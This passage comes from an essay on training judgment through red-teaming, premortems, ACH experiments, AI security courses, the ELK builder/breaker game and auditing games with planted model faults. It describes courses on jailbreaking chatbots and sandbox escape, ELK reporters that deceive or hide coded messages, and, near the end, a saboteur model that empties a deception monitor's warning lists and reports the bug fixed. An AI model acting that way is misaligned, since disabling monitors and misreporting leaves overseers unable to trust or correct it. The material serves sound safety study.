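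Organizers are trying to keep human skill visible. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of AI and ranked them separately. *ritsec 2026*, written by a contest organizer, says that the separate ranking carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to cheat. Hackfest, a large security event in Canada, had separate scoreboards for players with and without AI in 2026. Twice as many people signed up to play without AI as with it, which suggests that many players still want to do the work themselves. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026), written by the contest's team leader, calls the split a success but says that it turned the volunteers into "AI police" who had to question teams they suspected of cheating. Not every volunteer was comfortable doing so.

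Debono would rather change the challenges than ban AI. In June 2026 he ran one in which teams worked out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then wrote programs to play against the other teams' programs. A team's score depended on how well its program did, so there was no single answer for an agent to find. Debono thought the scores reflected each team's effort well, and the teams took different approaches, which they discussed afterwards. He doesn't yet know how to design similar challenges for cryptography or websites.

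## Red-team courses and experiments on organised criticism

A capture-the-flag player learns within a second whether her answer is right, but an officer planning an invasion can't try it out first, so he may ask colleagues to look for flaws in the plan. Soldiers call such critics a "red team", a term they also use for people who play the enemy. From the mid-2000s until 2021, the US Army trained such critics at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Its students practiced criticizing plans and arguments, and alignment researchers do similar work when they criticize a safety scheme on paper.

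Coffee or Die Magazine traces the school to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when a Pentagon team concluded that groupthink and rigid preconceptions were keeping commanders from adapting to insurgents. The longest course took 18 weeks and was mainly for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. According to UFMCS, students studied world religions, non-Western theory and systems of critical thinking, worked through case studies and spent a week getting practical experience.

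### What the Army taught

UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* describes nearly fifty techniques, many of them adapted from books on management and intelligence. One of the simplest is to list a plan's assumptions. For each one, students ask why they are so confident in it, what could undermine it, whether it used to be true but no longer is, and what would change if it were false. If they don't know where to start, they draw lines between assumptions that depend on each other and begin with the one that has the most lines. A plan to supply a remote base might assume that a bridge is open, that local drivers will turn up and that fuel will be cheap. If all of these depend on one friendly governor staying in office, the planners should first examine whether the governor will stay. Yudkowsky's character Coral suggested a similar exercise for training deep security.

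Students also practiced seeing a situation as the opponent sees it. UFMCS warned them about "mirror imaging", which means expecting other people to think and act as we do. In an exercise called "4 Ways of Seeing", they worked out how each side saw itself and how it saw the other. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) illustrates this skill with the deception that preceded the Normandy landings. Allied planners invented an army, put General Patton in charge of it and pretended to station it opposite the Pas-de-Calais. The trick depended on knowing what the Germans expected the Allies to do, and it kept German troops in the wrong place even after the real invasion began.

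Much of the rest concerned group pressure. Few people will contradict the boss in a meeting, so UFMCS recommended asking the most junior person to speak first. Participants could also write down their ideas before anyone spoke, or submit them anonymously so that the group judged each idea without knowing whose it was.

The premortem, invented by Gary Klein, who had studied the fire commanders, combines several of these methods. Suppose a hospital is about to introduce new software for patient records. The staff who know the plan meet and accept as fact that it has failed. Each person spends several minutes alone writing down reasons, such as "the night nurses never got any training". Then they take turns reading out their reasons until nobody has any left, and nobody may criticize an idea, even by rolling their eyes. Afterwards, the group returns to the plan, makes somebody responsible for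 dealing with each cause of failure, and rereads the list as the work goes on. Builder/breaker exercises in alignment are a kind of premortem, since the breaker has to describe how a scheme fails.

### Did the graduates plan better?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of plans made by the school's graduates with plans made by similar officers who didn't attend. *Integrating critical thinking in the U.S. Army* (Dietz and Schroeder, 2012) reviewed how red-team members were taught and how their teams used the training. *Developing Army Leaders* (Straus, Shanley and colleagues, 2014) recommended surveying graduates of a different Army course in critical thinking, and their supervisors, about its effect on the graduates' later work. Even that would have been a fairly weak test, because supervisors' answers may depend on whether they like subordinates who question everything.

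The Army stopped funding the school in October 2021 and moved its $2.5 million budget to other priorities. Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) quotes the director, Mark French, as saying that the Army would no longer be able to train red teamers. Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian to graduate from the school's Red Team Leader program, said it was widely regarded as the best training of its kind in the world. He may well be right, but a school can have an excellent reputation even if no one has checked what its graduates do differently.

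Oren, an Army Reserve officer, wants the Army to reopen the school and put trained red-team members in units as small as battalions. His evidence is Army doctrine, historical cases and interviews. Besides Normandy, he cites the 1989 invasion of Panama, where a retired general credits his division's success to its red-team analysis. Both operations happened long before the school opened, so they can't show that its course works. Oren also chose them knowing that they had succeeded. To learn how much the criticism helped, we would need to know about plans that failed despite red-team review and plans that succeeded without it.

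Oren also thinks that red teams could have prevented mistakes in planning the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The general commanding the Army's V Corps said that the enemy was not exactly the one "we war-gamed against". Without hindsight, a red team would have had to pick the assumption to question out of a long list, and then persuade the commander that it mattered more than the others.

### More objections or better judgment?

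Techniques like the premortem are easier to test than an 18-week course because an experimenter can assign people to use them or not. But the tests have measured quite different things, and some of the best-known results are about how many objections people raise.

In a 1989 experiment on what they called prospective hindsight, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they explained it as something that had definitely happened. The certainty of the outcome seems to have mattered more than whether it was set in the past or the future, which supports the rule that everyone in a premortem must accept the failure as a fact. Klein cited the experiment in a 2007 article that made the premortem popular, where he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.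 But the experimenters only counted and classified the reasons and didn't test whether they were correct.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They had 178 people evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing arguments for and against the plan. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most.

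Lowering people's confidence makes their forecasts more accurate only if they were overconfident. Suppose a certain kind of plan succeeds 60% of the time, and a group is 90% sure of every one. Its average Brier score, the measure used in the forecasting tournaments, will be 0.66, where lower is better. If a premortem brings the group down to 70%, the score improves to 0.50. But if such plans succeed 95% of the time, the same drop in confidence worsens the score from 0.10 to 0.22. In both cases the group is still equally sure of every plan, so a researcher choosing between alignment proposals couldn't use its forecasts to tell which ones will fail.

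The evidence is somewhat better for devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against a proposal. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. Some of these experiments used prediction tasks, so the researchers could score the answers, which is much closer to measuring judgment than counting reasons is. But the participants used criticism that the experimenters supplied, so the result doesn't show that practising as a devil's advocate improves someone's later judgment.

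Criticism may also work less well when everyone knows that the critic is playing a part. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared several versions of a devil's advocate with a person who sincerely disagreed with the group. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the advocates, plausibly because people feel less need to reconsider their views when they think their critic doesn't believe what he is saying. If so, an organization that appoints someone to attack ideas at every meeting might benefit less than one that hires people who disagree and lets them speak.

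### Fifty analysts and four tribes

A test of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the best answer was known, shows most clearly how far thorough criticism can be from good judgment. Intelligence agencies teach ACH to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first guess. After the September 11 attacks and the false reports of weapons in Iraq, a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques, and ACH is one of the best known. The US government's manual says that ACH has "proved to be a highly effective technique", but *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that the manual cites no evidence for this.

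The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. She adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the fewest points against it wins. Suppose five pieces of evidence get ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for a second. The second wins by −1 to −2, although hardly any evidence supports it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. A single awkward fact rarely refutes a claim about what a particular government is doing, whereas one black swan does refute the claim that all swans are white.

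*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and were told to use it. The other half got the training after the task. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each of those characteristics was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango.

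To find the best answer, an analyst could multiply each tribe's share of the population by the probability of each fact in that tribe, then scale the four results so they add up to 100%. This method assumes the facts are independent of one another within each tribe. It gives Conda 46%, Dengo 31%, Bango 15% and Acanda 8%.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
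| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |

The trained analysts did more of what a critical thinking course asks for, but they chose the right tribe about as often as the others. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so neither group did very well.

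Ignoring the tribes' sizes was a serious mistake. An analyst who used all 12 facts perfectly but forgot the sizes would give Acanda 36% and Conda 33%, and so would pick Acanda, the rarest of the four tribes. ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. Its other steps may have kept the trained analysts so busy that they forgot the sizes, but the experiment can't establish whether this happened.

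Mandel and colleagues analyzed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. The trained group was better at judging which facts were useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. A statistical procedure helped far more than the training did. When the researchers made each analyst's probabilities consistent with each other and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

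The trained analysts didn't follow ACH very closely, however. Only five based their conclusions on the inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires. Dhami and colleagues also chose a problem that suits ACH badly because the tribes differ so much in size, and it gave exact percentages, which real analysts rarely get. Their participants had worked as analysts for an average of only 14 months. People with more practice might apply the method better, or they might learn when to ignore it.

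Results from other tests of ACH haven't been much better. In a small 2008 study described by Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced bias in people with no analysis experience but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) tried the method on criminal evidence. Participants paid more attention to evidence of innocence whether or not they used ACH, so the bias it was supposed to correct didn't appear. Those who used ACH also failed to apply it properly.

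### Courses for people who work on AI

The AI Security Bootcamp was a four-week course held in London in August 2025. Its organizers promised AI safety researchers and engineers "a well-practiced security mindset", which makes it one of the most direct attempts to bring security training into AI safety. Open Philanthropy supported the course and also paid for the interviews with security professionals. Participants needed a working knowledge of machine learning but could be fairly new to security.

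The curriculum began with cryptography and networks and moved on to the hardware and software that AI systems run on. It then covered attacks on the models themselves. In a dataset trojan, for instance, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. A typical day started with a lecture or a close look at a real vulnerability, and participants spent most of the remaining time programming in pairs. In the last week, each participant worked on a project with a mentor, such as reproducing a major cyberattack in a controlled environment.

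The organizers designed the next course, a week in Singapore in April 2026, for security professionals instead. They wanted 10 to 12 people with at least five years' experience, who didn't need any background in AI. The program included tricking chatbots into ignoring their rules, escaping from the restricted environments AI agents run in, and protecting a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it exactly. It also covered AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its users.

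One exercise in the Singapore program looks especially useful for training judgment. On the first day, participants would work out how someone might attack a particular AI system. On later days, they would attack and defend the same system, so they could find out which of their predictions were wrong and which weaknesses they had missed. Many security exercises start with the attack, so players never have to commit to a view about where the system is weak.

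Neither course seems to have published results on what participants could do afterwards. The London course probably taught people a good deal about security, since four weeks of practice with mentors usually does. It is much harder to say whether they left with a new habit of noticing weaknesses. One test would be to give accepted applicants and similar rejected ones an unfamiliar, flawed research plan six months later, without mentioning security, and compare how often each group notices the flaw. This would be more informative than a survey on the last day, which wouldn't settle the question. A list of the impressive jobs participants took later wouldn't settle it either, because the organizers chose people who were already likely to get them.

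*Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners*, by Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, evaluates a program at Loyola University Chicago for people who work with AI. Participants attended evening workshops that combined an hour of lectures or discussion with an hour in a computer lab. They learned, for example, to attack image classifiers and to defend against the same attacks. The program held 12 workshops in 2024 and 6 in early 2025.

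Nazari and colleagues say that it engaged 78 participants and improved their knowledge, but far fewer people provided the evidence:

| | 12 workshops | 6 workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 26 | 30 |
| Completed the program | 5 | 11 |
| Answered the final survey | 2 | 5 |

The enrollments add up to 56, and the paper doesn't explain the other 22 people. In the shorter program, 19 people took a test at the start and averaged 20% on questions about AI security. The five who took it at the end averaged 56%, with scores of 3, 6, 7, 12 and 14 out of 15, but they may have known more than the others from the beginning. The published averages and medians are even consistent with nobody learning anything, if those five got the same scores at the start and the other 14 did badly. That probably isn't what happened, since people who attend six workshops usually pick up something. The researchers could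 have ruled it out by reporting those five people's earlier scores.

Nazari and colleagues also conclude that the shorter format had a higher completion rate without sacrificing learning. The completion rate rose from 19% to 37%, but the groups were so small that the increase could easily be chance. Survey answers from two people in one program and five in the other can't show that the two groups learned equally well. The evaluator's observations are probably more useful to anyone planning a similar course. Some participants couldn't unzip a file, so the labs were too hard for them, while others had years of experience with AI. Deliberate practice would have required a different exercise for each of them.

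Even a convincing rise in test scores would have shown only that people knew more. Nazari and colleagues cite an eight-month study of ordinary security training that found no relationship between how recently employees had completed the training and how well they avoided phishing.

### Red teams that rarely meet

People who attack AI models and people who attack computer networks both call their work red teaming, but the two groups mostly have their own conferences, tools and researchers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI papers described exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers didn't report several standard stages of a cyber operation, such as agreeing on its scope or scanning the system for weak points. Published papers may not reflect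 everything that red teams do, especially since companies keep much of this work private.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams and cyber red teams to merge. An attacker will take the easiest route, whether it goes through the model or through the ordinary software around it. A company might spend months teaching its chatbot not to reveal customers' records but leave the database open to anyone who guesses its address. Cyber red teams would look for the open database, and they have established rules for what a team may attack and how to report what it finds.

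Some people think a merger with security would force unsuitable methods on a young field. AI models fail in ways that are hard to predict or explain, and many of their known weaknesses have no fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that security has unfixable flaws too. Some processors have had one for years, and engineers respond by making attacks harder and adding other layers of protection. They have a good case for testing the systems that companies use today, which combine models with ordinary software.

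Their case is weaker for the skill alignment researchers want. An experienced network attacker could teach a safety researcher a lot about how someone might steal a model, but less about whether a training method will give the model the right goals. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment differs from the usual threats because the software itself is the adversary. The nearest equivalent they find in security is the insider threat, such as an employee who misuses their access to harm the company.

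## Alignment researchers' own exercises in breaking proposals

Scientists usually develop judgment by trying things and finding that many don't work. In 2023, the alignment researcher Lauro Langosco pointed out that people researching the safety of AI systems that don't exist yet get little of this feedback. The best substitute Langosco knew of was a two-step exercise. In the builder step, trainees write a plan for avoiding a disaster. In the breaker step, they work out the details until they can see how the plan fails. They then repair the plan or start again with a new one.

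Suppose the plan is to build an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and so has no reason to act against anyone. The breaker asks what its developers would do with it. A less careful company might build a dangerous AI six months later, and the oracle would not have prevented that. The builder then suggests asking the oracle how to persuade the other company to stop. The plan now resembles the one Viliam Bur criticized with his story about the patient and the disease, so a breaker who knows the story already has the next objection.

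### One person playing both sides

Builder/breaker began as a research method, and people only later recommended it as training. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described alternating between thinking of a plausible method for training a safe AI and thinking of a plausible story about how that method fails. He most wants to rule out an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. He also rejects a method if it would make an AI too expensive to compete with unsafe ones.

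Christiano rejects a method on the basis of a single failure story, because he wants a method that works whatever future AI systems turn out to be like. This standard is very demanding, but it lets him work quickly, since thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time.

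The rules depend heavily on what counts as "plausible". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is good enough. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", which he called a "pretty low bar".

Some of these stories still turn out to be impossible. One of Christiano's concerned an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, so that people can't find the things they care about in its calculations. But the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano dropped that version and then found that an AI with a less detailed but still very alien picture of the world would cause the same problem. His mistake therefore didn't matter much in the end, though it might have.

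Christiano compares his method with the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They later replaced the stories with exact definitions of security. He admits that alignment is harder to pin down. A computer scientist can specify every point and line in a network on which an algorithm is slow, but nobody can specify everything in a story about the future.

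### The diamond in the vault

The names "builder" and "breaker" come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Latent knowledge is what an AI has worked out but doesn't show in its output. ELK is the problem of getting the AI to report this knowledge honestly.

The report describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's many devices, and people watch the diamond through a camera. A predictor within the AI uses the footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

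A video can look good even after the diamond is gone. Some plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the actions involved may be too complicated for people to follow. But the predictor must have used information about the picture to predict what the camera would show. If people could find out from the predictor whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan.

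The builder therefore proposes adding a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it will keep answering honestly in hard ones.

To break this proposal, the breaker describes two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief carries the diamond out in full view, both answer that it has gone. They also agree on all the other easy cases, so they get the same training score, and nothing in the training favors the honest direct translator. If a thief hides behind a perfect picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers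 that it is safe. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator.

A proposal must work even if the builder finds the breaker's case implausible. To make their cases easy to think about, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of facts linked by probabilities. They accept that a real AI would be much messier. But they see no contradiction in a predictor that works this way, so the proposal has to work for such a predictor, "regardless of how likely that is".

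To repair the proposal, the builder has a person operate the vault during training, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and decides that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this viewer now gives the wrong answer in training and loses points, while the direct translator doesn't.

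The breaker answers with a better imitator, a reporter that works out what an extremely careful person would conclude after checking for every weakness a person could think of. It detects number 9 and does as well in training as the direct translator. Later, the AI finds a plan that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The imaginary person can't check for a weakness that depends on physics she has never heard of, so the reporter says the diamond is safe.

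The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training an AI that can explain its discoveries might take far more computing power than training one that only makes good predictions. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and an AI that could also explain why a protein folds in a particular way might need much more computing power to train. Developers who insisted on explanations would then fall behind those who didn't.

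The report continues like this for many rounds, and the builder's proposals hold up better in some than in others. One proposal penalizes reporters for using a lot of computation, in the hope that looking up an answer takes less computation than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues found a possible counterexample but thought it left "much more hope" than the earlier ones, and they suggested researching the idea further.

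Under their rules, a breaker's counterexample counts only if the AI understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Replacing the diamond with a fake qualifies, but a dispute over whether a badly chipped diamond is still the same diamond doesn't, because people could reasonably disagree about the answer.

### A contest with 197 entries

In early 2022 the center invited the public to play the builder, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a good proposal. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, encouraged others to join him in what he called the "ELK game". According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the center awarded $70,000 in the first round, and Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on the center's board. He was not a complete beginner, though, since the report thanks him in particular for his comments.

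Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The entries overlapped more than the judges had expected, and most explored approaches the center had already considered. This might be because people who think hard about the problem tend to arrive at the same ideas, but the entrants had also read the same report and been told in the center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* which directions looked promising.

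The judges grouped about 90% of the entries into families and published counterexamples to them. The table shows some of the main ones.

| What the proposal did | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state to choose at random among stories that fit the video |
| Penalize reporters that would help someone predict human beliefs | The reporter scrambles its model of people so that nobody can reuse it |
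| Reward answers that help another AI do a task | The reporter hides a coded message in its choice of answers |
| Penalize answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes slightly | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding "not" is a slight change that reverses the honest answer |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor starts to reason in a new way, and imitating people is the easiest way to keep up |

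In every row, giving answers that pass the developers' test may be easier than telling the truth. A player who has seen this pattern five times will probably look for it in the sixth proposal, much as the experienced hackers recognized a familiar kind of bug.

An entry won a prize if the judges thought it survived all the counterexamples published so far, even if they could think of a new one. For example, a reporter can easily hide a coded message in the wording of its answers. The judges thought something like this was almost always possible, so entries that allowed it got only an honorable mention. Other entries prevented simple codes by restricting the wording and checking that answers were consistent. The judges could break those only by imagining a reporter that encoded its message in facts nobody could check, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered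 this a substantial extra assumption and awarded those entries prizes.

So the prizes depended on how much the judges had to assume to break a proposal. That is more informative than just calling the proposal broken, but it is still an opinion. The Alignment Research Center said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent sign that an idea had little value.

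The judges had a counterexample for every family of proposals they described, including the prizewinners. Someone who marked every entry as flawed without reading it would rarely have disagreed with them. The contest therefore gave people practice in finding flaws and avoiding known ones, but little practice in recognizing a sound proposal.

The results also don't show whether anyone improved. The center didn't publish a comparison of repeat entrants' first and second attempts, and the change in standards would have made one hard to interpret.

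The Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest gives entrants much clearer feedback. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for better estimation algorithms for randomly generated neural networks, and a leaderboard shows graded submissions. According to *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the center also awards some prizes at its discretion. Entrants can learn from their scores whether their algorithms have improved, but not whether they have become better at judging alignment proposals, because the contest doesn't involve judging any.

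### What a successful break establishes

A counterexample refutes the claim that a proposal works in every case, but it doesn't show that the proposal will probably fail. In the vault example, the breaker shows that an honest reporter and a dishonest one can get the same training score. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one the training would produce. That is a good reason to worry about the proposal, but the breaker hasn't shown that AI systems trained this way will lie.

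Abram Demski, who edited LessWrong's entry on the security mindset, thinks this mistake is common. His example in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) is wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, as Nick Hay said AIXI would. People who read about alignment could easily think researchers are sure this will happen. Demski says these readers are mistaking a breaker's statements for predictions. If somebody proposed a safety plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would just as readily ask what happens if it doesn't.

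Demski also describes a version of the game in which the builder argues only that a plan will probably work and states the assumptions this depends on. The breaker then looks for counterexamples likely enough to matter. An unlikely one may still matter if it suggests many others. A plan with twenty independent ways to fail, each with a 2% chance of happening, has about a 33% chance of failing in at least one of them.

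He prefers to think of the game as cooperative. Both players want to find plans that work. One guards against accepting a bad plan, and the other against rejecting a good one. A helpful breaker looks for an objection that rules out many similar plans at once. If the breaker can only raise a fiddly technical point, that is encouraging, because it suggests the plan makes sense overall and now needs more detail.

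A reader objected that in practice the game pushes people away from promising ideas. The reader imagined training an AI by rewarding it whenever it approached a diamond. The AI might come to care about diamonds or about the reward process. Which happens depends on details of the training, and researchers could learn a lot about it from experiments. A breaker tends to say that because the second outcome is possible, simple rewards won't work. The builder then invents something more complicated to avoid a danger that might not exist, and after several rounds the discussion has little to do with real AI systems.

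Demski replied that the builder can defend the simple plan, and that if the disagreement depends on something testable, the builder can test it as the next move. He also admitted he is biased against such experiments, because he doubts that results from today's systems will hold for much more capable ones. Boaz Barak, who expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, would presumably worry less. So the value of a break depends partly on an older disagreement about how much future AI will resemble today's, which the game can't settle.

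The objection seems especially serious for beginners. Christiano has a reason for rejecting a method after one plausible failure, and he knows his standard is unusually strict. A trainee may learn the habit without the reason and drop an idea that only needed to be tested experimentally.

### Six weeks with a mentor

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who mentors newcomers, thinks they should usually drop their first ideas. Wentworth (2022), in *most people start with the same few bad ideas*, guesses that about three quarters of newcomers from machine learning begin by proposing to train one AI to help align another. His impression is that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to work that might be useful, and that they can get there much faster by looking for problems in their own plans.

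Wentworth's version of the exercise is the Alignment Game Tree. Rohan, a participant, describes it in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, an account of a six-week online course. Trainees worked in groups of two or three on a shared document. One person listed as many alignment proposals as possible, and the others wrote objections underneath. The proposer could add a repair below an objection, the critics could attack the repair, and so on. Wentworth told them to cover many proposals instead of examining a few in depth.

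The trainees played again in the fifth week, after reading about problems that other researchers had raised. This time they also looked for failures that kept appearing across different proposals. Wentworth thinks these are the core problems researchers have to face. That makes the second round more useful for training judgment than the first, because trainees have to produce objections and also decide which ones matter most.

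Rohan noted that playing quickly requires already knowing a number of proposals and their weaknesses, and suggested that people who don't know them look them up as they play.

In another exercise, the trainees read summaries of published experiments and explained how each might fail to measure what the researchers thought it measured. This kind of attack is probably closer to everyday research than breaking grand plans. But the trainees had only the summaries, so they couldn't find out which of their suspicions were right.

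The trainees did get a definite answer in the first week, from an exercise with a toy car track. Wentworth planned to roll a metal ball down the track and off a table, and they had to work out where to put a cup to catch it, in as few tries as possible. The ball would either land in the cup or miss, whereas the Game Tree has no test with such a clear result.

### Learning the mentor's opinions

After an earlier course with about a dozen trainees, Wentworth estimated that the program had saved the typical participant about three years. He called this a "very tentative and subjective impression".

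Saving three years out of five in one summer would be extraordinary for any kind of training. He reached that figure by judging the trainees' project ideas himself against those he would expect from someone three years further along. He had also taught the trainees, the course included much besides breaking proposals, and there was no comparison group.

Wentworth's estimate also depends on his view of which ideas are bad. One reader thought training an AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, though more a research topic than a single idea. If so, some of the trainees who gave it up may have become worse at choosing projects, even though Wentworth would count this as progress. The ShadowBox results for Marines have the same problem, since the Marines scored higher by agreeing with a chosen panel of experts.

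Several of Wentworth's readers worried that trainees would absorb their mentor's assumptions. One pointed out that the mentor's reason for rejecting an idea might be wrong, and that a trainee used to hearing such reasons is unlikely to notice. Another worried about an exercise in which trainees spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say and a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky. This reader suspected that too many people thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms had already harmed the field.

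Wentworth answered that he usually gives trainees little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He prefers them to practice with people at their own level, whom they will readily contradict. He had presented the prediction exercise as a way of keeping his opinions separate from theirs, and he thought this had worked. When he disagreed with one trainee, the trainee would reply that the imaginary Wentworth had already said the same thing, and would keep disagreeing.

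Concrete counterexamples are a better protection because anyone can check them. A reader of the ELK report doesn't need to trust Christiano to see that two reporters that give the same answers in training get the same score. Christiano's story about the atom-by-atom simulation was specific enough for him to discover that it was impossible. A mentor who only says a proposal "feels doomed" gives trainees nothing to check, so an exercise should require the breaker to describe a particular case.

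This protection covers only part of the argument. Trainees can check that a failure follows from the breaker's assumptions, but usually not whether those assumptions will hold for a future AI. For example, whether imitating a person is easier than telling the truth depends on how the AI works inside. Trainees who have to decide which assumptions deserve attention may well adopt the mentor's answer.

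### No before-and-after test

The evidence that builder/breaker exercises improve judgment consists of reports from people who use them. Christiano finds the method productive in his own research, and Demski says the explicit description clarified some things for him. Langosco was confident that the basic idea was useful but less sure of the details, and Wentworth saw his trainees progress. These people know the work well, so their agreement is a good reason to try the exercise. But Christiano was describing how he does research, which doesn't show that a beginner would learn to do it by copying him. The others had chosen to teach or write about something they already liked.

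Nobody seems to have published a test of players' judgment before and after practice. Wentworth suggested a rough measure of progress: how often people switched to new projects or ideas. He acknowledged that it would stop working if people aimed for it directly. It also can't distinguish someone who has learned to recognize bad ideas from someone who gives up on good ones too quickly.

The ELK contest left enough material for a better test. Researchers could take entries whose counterexamples are public and give them to people who haven't seen either. They could count how many of the flaws each person finds before and after a month of practice, and compare the results with a control group that spends the month on something else. This would still measure only skill at breaking proposals, because no proposal from the contest is known to be sound.

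## Alignment exercises with a planted answer

Researchers can plant a known fault in a model, but they can't plant a sound alignment proposal in an exercise, because nobody knows of one for certain. To plant a fault, they give an existing model extra training until it misbehaves in a way they have chosen, and they record what they did. Other people, who don't know what the fault is, then try to find it. This is called an auditing game. The record serves as the ground truth, so if a player reports that a model quietly favors Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy, anyone can check the report against it. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism" because it stands in for a dangerous model, much as a lab mouse stands in for a patient.

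### Five models in two hours

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, audits new models before releasing them. An automated agent runs many test conversations with the model, and a human researcher reviews the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would catch a model that was openly sabotaging the company. They trained three versions of Claude to do this and added two benign versions. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the human part of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

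Some of the sabotage was blatant. In one test, a program that monitors AI systems for signs of deception kept running out of memory, and a user asked a model to fix it. The model replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage and contained clear evidence against the other two. But the evidence got lost when the agent combined its notes into a summary and average scores, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. Suppose a model has 400 conversations, of which five contain sabotage and score 10 for bad behavior, while the rest score 3. The average is about 3.1, close to the 3.0 of a harmless model.

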